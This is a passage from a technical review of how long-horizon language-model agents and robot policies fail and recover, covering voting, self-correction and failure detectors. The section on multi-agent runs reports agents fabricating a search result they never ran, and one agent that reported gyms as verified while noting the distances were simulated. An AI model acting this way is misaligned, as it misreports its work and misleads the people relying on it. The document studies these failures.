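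These results don't quite show that MAKER would fail on the puzzle, because Pushkin and Abbé tested its voting rule without its rule for discarding responses. For Towers of Hanoi, MAKER rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar check for this puzzle would reject any board without n checkers of each colour, which would catch the errors that Pushkin and Abbé describe as most common. They say only that it is unclear how well such discarding handles consistent errors. The check would miss a mistake that keeps the count the same, such as recording a ledger entry under the wrong category.

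### How LEAD looks ahead

LEAD first collects n separate predictions of the next step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, it collects predictions of the next eight steps, some starting from the current position and some from the position before it. A prediction from the earlier position counts only if its first step matches the move LEAD already made. Each prediction that counts adds one vote on the current step, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

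This works because a step can be hard at the start of a response and easy later on. On the hardest step for GPT-5.2 at n = 15, the model was right in 50% of samples that began there, 74% of those that began one step earlier and 100% of those that began two steps earlier. Of the samples that began one step earlier, 74% also got their first step right. Probably the same responses got both steps right, so nearly every prediction that passes LEAD's filter should be right. Each round then adds one vote that is right half the time and one that is almost always right, so the wrong answer is very unlikely to take the lead.

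LEAD prevents some errors but does not undo them. Once it accepts a wrong step, its filter discards any later prediction that gets that step right. The opening vote can also approve a mistake. If 90% of a model's samples give the same wrong answer, 17 samples will all agree on it about 17% of the time, whereas 70 samples almost never will. Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of samples to 70 for GPT-5.2 at size 17 and Qwen at size 16, because otherwise almost every run would have failed. They had the correct solutions, and a designer without them could not have told whether the samples were agreeing on a right answer or a wrong one.

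Removing parts of the method affected the two models tested differently. For o4-mini at n = 13, success fell from 76% to 28% without the extra steps of lookahead, and to zero without votes from the earlier position. For GPT-5.2 at n = 15, success fell from 100% to 32% without the extra lookahead, and to 60% without those votes. Pushkin and Abbé consider the votes more important, but removing the extra lookahead lowered GPT-5.2's success more.

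LEAD also uses more tokens than step-by-step voting. With o4-mini at n = 13, it used about 7 million tokens per puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for step-by-step voting. With GPT-5.2 at n = 17, it used 43.5 million, compared with 2.1 million.

### Votes that share an error

Samples that fail together on the same steps have correlated errors. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, give a formula for how much this weakens a vote. If N votes are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between two of them, the share of right votes has variance

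p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

With ρ = 0, this shrinks towards zero as N grows. Otherwise it approaches a floor of p(1 − p)ρ.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p = 0.7. With 25 independent votes, the share of right votes typically differs from 70% by about 9 percentage points, so it seldom drops below one half. If the correlation between votes is ρ = 0.2, the share typically differs by 22 points, and even an unlimited number of votes only reduces that to about 20, so a majority for the wrong answer remains quite possible. Any number of correlated votes reduces the variance no more than 1 ÷ ρ independent votes would, which is five in this example.

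With many votes, how often the majority is wrong depends on the share of cases where the model's samples are wrong more than half the time. The variance does not determine it. Anchan and Sen (2026) show this in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, a theoretical study of when dividing work between models helps. In their simplest example, all the samples are copies of one answer with probability ρ and are independent otherwise, so the majority's error rate cannot fall below ρε, where ε is the error rate of a single sample.

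The paper illustrates this with a ledger transaction, using an error rate of ε = 5.5% and a correlation between errors of ρ = 0.12. The floor on the error rate after voting is then 0.7%, but other patterns of error with the same correlation could leave it as high as 3.1%. If the steps are otherwise independent, a run of 100 transactions would succeed about half the time with a floor of 0.7% and about one time in 20 with a floor of 3.1%. Without voting, it would succeed about one time in 300, so voting can help a great deal and still leave the agent unreliable.

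For a run of a million steps, the per-step error rate that remains after voting must be about one in a million or less. Anchan and Sen add that the handoff between calls must be equally reliable, because voting cannot restore information that a summary left out. MAKER meets this condition by passing the position of every disk from each call to the next.

Making the samples less alike should lower the correlation between their errors. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different steps, which suggests mixing models, and Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the prompt between samples. Yang and colleagues instead replace the vote with a model that compares the samples' reasoning at the points where they diverge. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this model chose the right answer in 65% of cases where only a minority of samples had it. Across all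 problems in their main tests, it beat voting by about 3 percentage points on average. It cannot help when every sample is wrong.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A designer could also use the tokens for several votes on one longer attempt. Anchan and Sen compare N samples with a single call that has N times the thinking budget. Like voting, longer thinking can reduce the error rate only to some minimum, so with a large enough budget the better choice is the one with the lower minimum. In their simplest example, voting is better at large budgets if ρ is less than the ratio of the error rate after unlimited thinking to the error rate of one ordinary sample.

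In Anchan and Sen's worked example, an ordinary call fails 16.1% of the time and unlimited thinking would reduce this to 8%, so the threshold is ρ = 0.497. With ρ = 0.2, three votes fail 8.8% of the time and one call with three times the budget fails 9.1%. The gap widens as the budget grows, with failure rates approaching 3.2% for voting and 8% for longer thinking. With ρ = 0.8, voting cannot reduce the failure rate below 12.9%, and longer thinking is better. They chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them on a model.

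They did test their account of how finely to divide a task. A long context makes each step less reliable, but each handoff can lose information. If a handoff adds h to the risk of failure, and every step an agent has already carried adds r to the risk at its next step, the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about

√(2h ÷ r)

With h = 2% and r = 0.2%, that is four or five steps rather than one. Both kinds of loss were measured for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on artificial ledgers. The theory predicted that agents handling five transactions each would beat a single agent on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. They did, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. The result covers one model and one task, and all three lengths were well beyond the ten transactions at which the theory predicted that division would start to help.

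### Carrying exact numbers through 196 calls

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested a task in which each step again depends on the one before, but a single model keeps the state in its own context. The model, gpt-oss-120b, a larger one from the same family, had to compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a string of 32 characters. For a short text this takes 196 tool calls in 64 rounds. The model has to carry four numbers of up to ten digits and swap their positions after each round. An early error corrupts everything after it, and the model cannot guess the result.

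In the most demanding version, the "driver" model carries the numbers forward and sends each calculation to three samples of a second model, the "worker", which vote on the answer. Workers typically erred by adding correctly and then subtracting the wrong multiple of 2³². Voting removed most of the errors that a worker hadn't already caught. When complete runs still failed, it was nearly always because the driver had carried a number forward incorrectly, and correcting every worker's answer did not fix those runs.

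With one provider's copy of the model, the driver produced 34 results across all logged runs, and 21 were correct. Another 71 runs ended without a result. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 62% to 20%, which is somewhat too low because some were development runs that the researchers had aborted. A second provider's copy gave two results, both wrong. The driver's success rate fell sharply when the software removed its earlier reasoning from its context.

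Some of the driver's errors were consistent, like those on the hard steps in Checkers Jumping. In seven long runs, it skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and all seven failed. Voting on the calculations cannot prevent these skips, because the workers never receive the skipped rounds and the driver's decision to move on is sampled only once.

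## What an agent can correct by checking its own work

The MD5 driver might have caught its skipped rounds by checking its own log, which would have jumped from round 39 to round 48. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term intrinsic self-correction for this kind of check, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer without outside information.

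### What a second look can add

Re-reading gives an agent no new information about the world. Suppose the tunnel robot keeps a log of its wheel counts and gyroscope readings. By checking the log, it can discover that it added one movement twice, but not that its wheels slipped on a wet stretch if the log would be the same whether they gripped or slipped. Any review of the log then gives the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. If the wheels slipped on 30% of the drives that produce such a log, no review can be right about slipping on more than 70% of those drives.

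The file-editing agent has the same limit. During its ninth edit, it can compare its work with the file as it was before that edit and restore an entry it has just dropped. If it dropped the entry in the third edit and recalculated the total, the total matches the remaining entries by the ninth, and the loss can't be detected from the file alone. The agent could find the loss by opening a saved copy of the original, but that would be a new observation rather than re-reading.

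A slip is easier to repair because the agent already has what it needs for the right answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to add three-digit numbers. They trained simple classifiers to read the first digit of the correct sum from the network's internal signals. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time on a set of problems where the model got about half wrong. The classifiers could recover the two original numbers from an early layer but the sum only from later ones, which suggests that they were reading the model's partial result and not doing the addition themselves.

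Other classifiers predicted whether the model's answer would be wrong, again with over 90% accuracy. When the model redid the steps that a classifier flagged in word problems, it corrected up to 11% of its wrong answers without making any right answers wrong. Sun and colleagues needed correct answers to train these classifiers, so the agent got its correction signal in advance.

### The arithmetic of revision

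A review can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Let p be the share of answers that are right beforehand, c the chance that the review fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. After one pass, the share of right answers is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c

If 90% of an agent's answers are right before review (p = 0.9), and the review fixes 20% of the wrong answers (c = 0.2) and breaks 3% of the right ones (b = 0.03), accuracy falls to 89.3%. Right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the review breaks 2.7% of all answers and fixes only 2%.

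Repeated passes approach

c ÷ (b + c)

which is 0.87 in this example, and each pass covers 23% of the remaining distance. An agent that starts at 0.8 would therefore gain from the same review, reaching 0.816 after one pass. In general, a review helps only if c ÷ b is greater than p ÷ (1 − p). An agent that is right 99% of the time needs a review that is more than 99 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. With c = 0.2 and b = 0.03, reviewing every step would lower its accuracy per step from 99% to 96.2%, and the number of steps it completes half the time from 69 to 18.

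Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same formula, calling 1 − b the model's "confidence level" and c its "critique score". They measured both in one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close for the eight models and eight datasets they tried. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same, as the formula implies. They call the limit an upper bound, but this is true only for an agent that starts below it, since one that starts above it gets worse with every pass.

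The theory treats b and c as constant from round to round. This is reasonable for a single question, because Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer each time. It is an approximation for a whole set of questions, because the easiest errors are fixed first. If half the wrong answers have a 40% chance of being fixed and the other half have none, c starts at 20%, then falls as the errors that can't be fixed make up more of the remaining wrong answers.

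### The early negative result

Huang and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions, so the first drop was a net loss of eight answers, but the other three models also scored lower on GSM8K after two rounds. GPT-4 started with about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so a review had to be at least 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one to keep accuracy from falling.

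Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting gains from self-correction had used the known correct answers to decide when to stop revising. No right answer then goes back for review, so b is zero and accuracy can only rise. With this help GPT-4 reached 97.5%. Another study had described the task more fully in the review prompt than in the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full description in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

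Copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers got 83.0% of the GSM8K problems right using nine responses per problem, while a simple vote among nine separate responses got 88.2%.

### Errors that a model fixes only for other people

A model may leave an error in place because it doesn't know better or because it never reconsiders. To separate these causes, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. A model that corrects the first and not the second evidently has the knowledge it needs. The measure is

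blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own answer) ÷ (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of correct answers falls when an error is its own instead of the user's. If a model reaches the right answer in 60% of cases when the user makes the error and in 21% when the model does, its blind spot is 65%. The average for 14 open models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%, over problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics.

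Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In several common collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

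The 64.5% figure comes from errors that the researcher inserted, so it doesn't measure how often models overlook their own. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if a user had made them, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8%. They certainly had the knowledge to fix those errors, and may have had the knowledge to fix more. Every benchmark item also contains an error, so the benchmark measures c but not b. A model that reconsiders more readily may also abandon more right answers.

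A designer could use this result by passing an agent's work to a fresh session as if someone else had written it. The file-editing agent already works this way, because every session presents the file as the user's. The agent still can't restore a missing reimbursement if nothing in the file shows that it's missing.

### Finding an error and fixing it

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the faulty step, and producing a right answer. Three older models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Li then tested each model on its own wrong answers, with and without its own guess at the error's location as a hint.

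| Model | Accuracy before review | Wrong answers | Errors detected | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

How often a model detected errors was a poor predictor of how often it corrected them. Claude 3 Haiku detected one error in ten but corrected almost three in ten, presumably by solving the problem again without deciding that the first solution was wrong. The detection rates are hard to interpret on their own because Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that rejected every answer would have scored 100%.

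Li argues that stronger models fix a smaller share of their errors because the errors they still make are deeper. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, while 77% of DeepSeek's were mistakes in logic or in understanding the problem. The explanation is plausible, but 30 errors are too few to establish that DeepSeek's fix rate is really lower. Li also concludes that hints hurt every model, although DeepSeek fixed eight errors with hints and five without.

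With these fix rates, the revision formula implies that a review would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy as long as it made fewer than about 14% of the right answers wrong. For DeepSeek the limit is about 1%, mostly because it has so few wrong answers to fix. Li did not measure how many right answers the models would have made wrong.

### Tasks that contain their own check

More recent experiments found clear gains on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on problems that differ in how easily a model can check an answer. The easiest to check were SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Finding such values is hard, but checking them only requires going through the list. They also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level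 questions. They counted how many wrong answers each review corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong. The resulting rates for two of the models are below.

| Model | Task | Accuracy before and after review | Fix rate c | Break rate b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
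| DeepSeek V3.1 | SAT | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | BBEH, multiple choice | 39.0% → 42.8% | 11% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |

On SAT, the question contains everything needed to check the answer, so the models could fix most errors and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, both models changed most of their right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy rose only because they had many more wrong answers to correct. Many of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a second guess would often replace.

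Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy answers to each part of BBEH were to verify. Self-correction tended to help more on the parts rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). In a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue about 99% of the time and its score fell. The study compares each review with a single answer, so its results don't show whether a vote with the same number of calls would have done better.

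The file-editing agent can sometimes create a check of this kind. If it still has access to the ledger's old total, it can verify that the expense files it made from the ledger add up to that total. This would catch a lost reimbursement but not an entry filed under the wrong category.

Some measured gains and losses from self-review may have nothing to do with reasoning. Researchers usually have a program extract the final answer from a model's text, and count it as wrong if the program finds none. During a review, the model may state its answer more clearly, or run out of space before stating it. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) found in *The Calibration Floor* that changing the prompts could therefore turn an apparent harm into an apparent gain. In 14 combinations of model and task, they made the model state a readable answer from reasoning it had already written, which removed a median of 71%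 of the effect they had attributed to formatting. Most of their models had 12 billion parameters or fewer. In a limited test on two much larger models, accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points after review, but the net change was zero among answers that were readable both before and after.

An agent could also revise only when it is unsure. If it revises a share t of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, accuracy changes by

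(1 − p)·t·c − p·f·b

With the earlier values of p, c and b, and with t = 0.6 and f = 0.1, accuracy rises from 0.900 to 0.909 instead of falling. This requires that the agent's doubts track its real errors and that its review can fix them. Of the 29 main combinations that Chen and colleagues examined, only one came close to meeting both conditions, and its gain on fresh questions was negligible. The smallest models could not distinguish their good answers from their bad ones well enough, and the larger ones had almost nothing to gain from revision.

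### Whether reasoning models do better

Reasoning models make many of their corrections before they answer. In Tsui's tests, their blind spot was small, and some corrected their own errors more often than the user's. Adding "Wait" brought other models close to the same level. On problems with an inserted error, it raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, compared with 91% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Much of the reasoning models' advantage therefore seems to come from a habit of reconsidering, which fits the earlier finding that they resist self-conditioning.

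Reviewing an answer may add little if the model has already corrected itself while reasoning. Stav and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the smaller gains they found for their strongest model, Gemini Pro. Gemini Pro also had fewer errors to fix.

The advantage may not extend to open-ended work. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) asked eight leading models to write valid scientific test questions, criticise their own work and revise it. The first attempts contained about one valid question on average. Revision brought only modest gains, and the reasoning models did no better than the others. Tsui's problems each have one right answer that a model can recalculate, whereas a test question has to satisfy several rules at once, and many different questions could do so.

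### Evidence that agents leave unused

An agent on a long task can usually check the tool results and messages that accumulate as it works, as well as its own reasoning. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents use this material. They studied 95 failed runs of six systems in which several language-model agents work together, mostly on research questions. For each run, they identified the earliest error that led to the failure, then looked for anything in the record that contradicted it.

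Errors occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the 88 runs where this could be measured. In 42% of all 95 runs, the first error was a poor decision by an agent that had adequate information, and in 26% an agent had made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained contradicting evidence before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

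Something flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, typically with a new plan or another attempt, but no response removed the error completely. The new plan generally changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. Going back to a saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it after going back.

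The agents could have repaired most of these failures with evidence they already had but did not use. In the remaining 27 runs, the record contained no contradicting evidence, so a review would have had much less to work with.

The percentages depend on the judgement of a language model, Claude, which read each run and filled in a standard form. Wang and colleagues did not have people repeat the annotation. Their best outside check is a set of human labels for the decisive mistake in each of 88 runs, which fell within one step of Claude's choice in 59% of cases. The human label and Claude's choice need not match, because an early false belief may do no harm until a later decision relies on it. The researchers also annotated whichever batches they could afford rather than a random sample.

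A more serious limit is that the study includes only failed runs. Suppose contradicting evidence turns up in 1,000 runs, and in 900 of them the agent uses it and succeeds. The evidence could still go unused in 88% of the other 100. The 88% figure therefore applies only to failed runs and is not the overall rate at which agents ignore evidence. A reader who knows that a run failed may also spot a contradiction more easily than an agent in the middle of it.

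### Training agents to recover

Ordinary runs, including successful ones, give a better idea of how often agents recover. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, used GPT-5.6 Terra to look for errors in runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks in which agents use software tools over many turns. About 84% of runs contained an error. The agent later recovered from 19% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14% of the runs that had any. On the benchmark with simulated customers, it corrected every error in only 3% of such runs. These rates again depend on a language model's judgement and describe one small model.

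Li and Cai's training method, ReflectPO, creates examples of recovery for the agent to learn from. The agent attempts a task several times, and the software finds points where attempts that had been identical diverged and ended with different rewards. A stronger model compares a poor attempt with a better one and writes a hint about which decision to reconsider. The software then restores the poor attempt to a point after its mistake, inserts the hint, and lets the agent continue from there. It does the same when an agent loops back to an earlier situation.

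The reward for a recovery is the improvement over the original attempt:

A = (r′ − r) ÷ σ

where r is the original attempt's final reward, r′ the reward after the hint, and σ a measure of how much rewards vary in that round of training. The software limits A to between −1 and 1 and applies it to every action after the restart. Before updating the network, it deletes the hint from the text, so the agent learns to make the correction without one.

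Training raised Qwen3-8B's combined score on the two benchmarks from 39.6 to 45.4, compared with 41.3 for Reinforce++, a standard method. Recovery improved less than the score did. The agent recovered from a share of its wrong steps that was 2.5 percentage points higher than with Reinforce++, and the share of runs in which it corrected every error was 2.7 points higher. It also made fewer errors, so better recovery probably explains only part of the higher score. Nearly half of the advantage over Reinforce++ remained when Li and Cai removed the recovery examples and kept only a more precise way of assigning credit to each action.

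Like DAgger, ReflectPO provides correction during training so that the agent needs less of it in use. The correction comes from task rewards and a stronger model's hints. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. The agent converts the sum to 2,857.14 US dollars but sets the limit at 20,000 dollars. It then notices the mismatch and corrects the limit, which it could do because the right figure was already in its record. If the conversion tool had returned a wrong but plausible rate, the agent could have reviewed the same record and found nothing to correct.

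## Recognising an unfamiliar situation when no correction will come

An agent that has received a wrong exchange rate may find nothing in its record to contradict it, but may still detect something unusual, such as a rate far outside the range in its training data. Similarly, the tunnel robot gets no report that its wheels are slipping on a wet floor, but the floor's reflections may look unlike anything in its recordings. A shift detector turns such differences into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It needs no labels in use, but it can only detect that an input is unfamiliar and cannot identify the right action.

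### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Some detectors estimate how probable an input is. Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested one called logpZO in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). It trains a network to turn random noise into descriptions of familiar camera images. For a new image, it runs the network backwards and takes the squared length of the resulting noise as the score. If the noise has 100 dimensions, familiar images should mostly score between about 70 and 130, so a designer might set the alarm at 140. This alarm misses unfamiliar inputs with unusually low scores. If a blank camera frame scores 20, for example, it counts as more typical than any familiar image, although no familiar image scores that low.

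A related method compresses an image, rebuilds it, and flags the image as unfamiliar if the difference from the original exceeds a threshold. The designer sets this threshold just above the errors on familiar images. The method fails when something new is easy to rebuild, as a smooth dark puddle might be.

A policy's network converts each image into a list of numbers, which gives the image a position in feature space. One detector that Römer and colleagues tested groups the positions from successful runs into clusters, then measures how far a new image lies from the centre of the nearest cluster. It raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs, partly because an image can be far from the familiar ones for reasons that don't affect the task. It can also miss real changes. If all the training floors were dry, the network may never have learned a feature for wetness, in which case an image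 of a wet floor will lie among those of dry floors.

Planners judge a learned model by how much several predictors disagree. The same test works for policies if the designer sets a limit on how far their proposed actions may differ. It also has the same weakness, since policies that share a gap in their data can agree on a wrong action.

A single network's confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether a situation is familiar. Suppose a classifier calculates the probability that a floor is dry as 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²ˣ), where x is a brightness reading, and its training readings lay between −1 and 1. At x = 1 it is 88% confident that the floor is dry. At x = 5, where it has no training data, it is 99.995% confident, because confidence keeps rising with distance from the boundary between the two labels.

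### Unfamiliar does not mean failing

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) objects to detectors based on reconstruction or similarity because a policy can often cope with a new situation. Römer and colleagues therefore built FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the images have been unfamiliar for several steps *and* the policy's predictions are uncertain. To measure this uncertainty, FIPER samples many plans from the same observation, sorts the positions they predict into bins and computes the entropy, which is higher the more evenly the samples fill the bins. Plans that split clearly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right fill only a few bins, so their entropy is low even though the two groups are far apart.

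Across five robot tasks, the most sensitive version of FIPER detected 91% of failures but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 13% and detection to 59%. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a method that passes each anomaly to a vision-language model, which discards those it classifies as harmless. This classification can also be wrong, and the agent will have no label with which to detect the error.

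### A detector for surgical robots

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents FoMo-FD, a detector that checks whether each new image is a normal result of what the robot has just done. It uses a model trained only on successful demonstrations. The model receives four past images and the four commands that follow them, and learns the range of images that normally result. When the real image arrives, the software runs the model backwards, as logpZO does, and scores the noise this produces.

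A detector that uses the robot's commands as well as its camera images can catch failures in which every image looks familiar. When researchers froze the wrist camera's picture, FoMo-FD detected the failure in nine of ten runs. The same kind of detector without the commands detected it in only two, because it could not tell that the picture should have changed. Measuring disagreement between three policies did not detect it in any run.

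The full test covered 20 kinds of failure in four tasks, two simulated and two on a real surgical robot, with 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. These are the results for the wrist camera, except that disagreement between policies used both cameras:

| What the detector scores | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| New image, given past images and commands (FoMo-FD) | 95.6% | 2.5% |
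| The same, without commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Probability of the image alone (logpZO) | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement between three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| The learned model's uncertainty about its prediction | 4.1% | 0% |

The last row is low because a model can be certain of what should happen next while something else happens.

Over four training runs, FoMo-FD detected an average of 93.4% of failures, with a 4.7% false alarm rate. Its performance depends heavily on the camera view, and with a fixed camera it detected only 46.2% of failures. It also detected fewer of the failures that arose naturally (87.8%) than of those the researchers induced (98.7%). Two false alarms in 80 successful runs are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 9%.

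When failures are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its detection and false-alarm rates are good. If ten runs in 1,000 fail, a detector with FoMo-FD's main results will catch nine or ten of them and raise about 25 false alarms, so only 28% of its alarms will be real. The detector can also become less sensitive as a failure continues. Huang and colleagues note that an already abnormal history may weaken the score, since the model compares each image with the ones before it.

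### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

Both research teams set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which limits how often a successful run triggers an alarm. Suppose the tunnel robot completes nine successful drives. For each one, the designer keeps only the highest score:

2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2, 5.0

The designer then chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, α, and sets the threshold to the score in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where N is the number of drives. For α = 0.2 this is position 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 4.2. If the tenth drive is also successful and comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It exceeds 4.2 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%.

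The calculation assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, but a low α requires many runs. A 5% limit requires at least 19 runs, and a 1% limit requires at least 99. Huang and colleagues used 19 runs for each task, so their threshold was the highest score in those runs.

The limit also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs. If the threshold is the highest of 19 calibration scores, there is a 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 14% chance that the true rate of false alarms is above 10%. The limit doesn't cover missed failures either, so an alarm that never sounds would meet it.

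### When the agent's actions change the data

The ranking argument requires the old runs and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change the probability of any set of scores. Successive camera images in one run are not exchangeable, because an early slip makes the next 50 images unusual too. Keeping one score per run avoids that problem, but the runs must still be exchangeable with each other.

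They stop being comparable when the agent behaves differently. Suppose engineers retrain the robot to drive faster, and this adds 1 to the score of every successful drive. Four of the nine drives above would exceed 4.2, so the false alarm rate would be about 44% instead of 20%. Responding to an alarm can have a similar effect. A robot that slows down after a mild warning spends longer in the tunnel, so its score is more likely to reach a new maximum.

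Römer and colleagues set limits of between 1% and 10% on the rate of false alarms, but the two kinds of threshold that their guarantee covers gave false alarms in 13% and 16% of successful runs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to runs under familiar conditions, because the tests also included objects of new sizes and in new positions. The researchers also used the same runs for training and calibration, although the theorem strictly requires separate runs.

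The main repair is to weight the old runs by how likely they are under the new policy. Each calibration run gets the weight

w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) ÷ π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

where π is the probability that a policy chooses action aₜ after history hₜ, and Π multiplies the ratios over all steps. The probabilities of the world's own behaviour cancel out, so the designer doesn't need to know them. If the new policy makes the three highest-scoring drives in the example three times as likely relative to the rest, each of them counts as three drives and the threshold rises to 5.0.

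The designer must know the action probabilities of both policies, and the old policy must sometimes have taken every action that the new one takes. The world must also have stayed the same. Long tasks add another difficulty. If each action in a 100-step run is just 5% more likely under the new policy, the run's weight is about 130, and it can determine the threshold almost alone. Collecting new calibration runs after each change of policy is often more practical, but somebody then has to confirm which runs succeeded, so the method needs feedback again.

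### Adapting without labels

Instead of raising an alarm, an agent can adjust its network to the new inputs, which researchers call test-time adaptation. Without labels, it has to learn from its own outputs. The best-known method, Tent, adjusts a classifier to reduce the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p·ln p

where p is the probability given to each class. For two classes, a 60–40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and a 90–10 prediction 0.33, so the adjustment makes the classifier more confident in whichever answer it already prefers.

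To see how this compounds, let z = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) measure the preference for one of two classes. If the method adjusted z directly, with learning rate η, each step would be

z ← z + η·z·p·(1 − p)

Each step moves z further from zero, whichever class is right. When z is close to zero, the step multiplies it by about 1 + η ÷ 4, which is the tunnel robot's recursion with an amplification above 1. This can help for a while when most predictions are right. But all inputs share the same network, which can reach zero entropy by giving every input the same answer with complete certainty. The classifier is then useless, a failure known as collapse.

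Language models can similarly train on their own majority vote. The model answers a question many times, and training rewards every response that matches the most common answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how often this supplies a wrong label when there are two possible answers. If each response is right with a probability of at most ½ − γ, the vote among m responses is wrong with probability at least

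1 − e^(−2mγ²)

If a model choosing between two labels is right 40% of the time, the majority vote over 200 independent responses has at least a 98% chance of being wrong. Sampling more responses makes the vote pick the wrong label more consistently, and the votes alone can't be used to tell a wrong label from a right one.

Training then makes the popular answer more popular. If a wrong answer starts with 55% of the votes and each round multiplies its odds by 1.5, it has 90% after five rounds. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) breaks this loop by having a second model turn each solution into a short program, run it, and give extra votes to solutions whose answer the program confirms.

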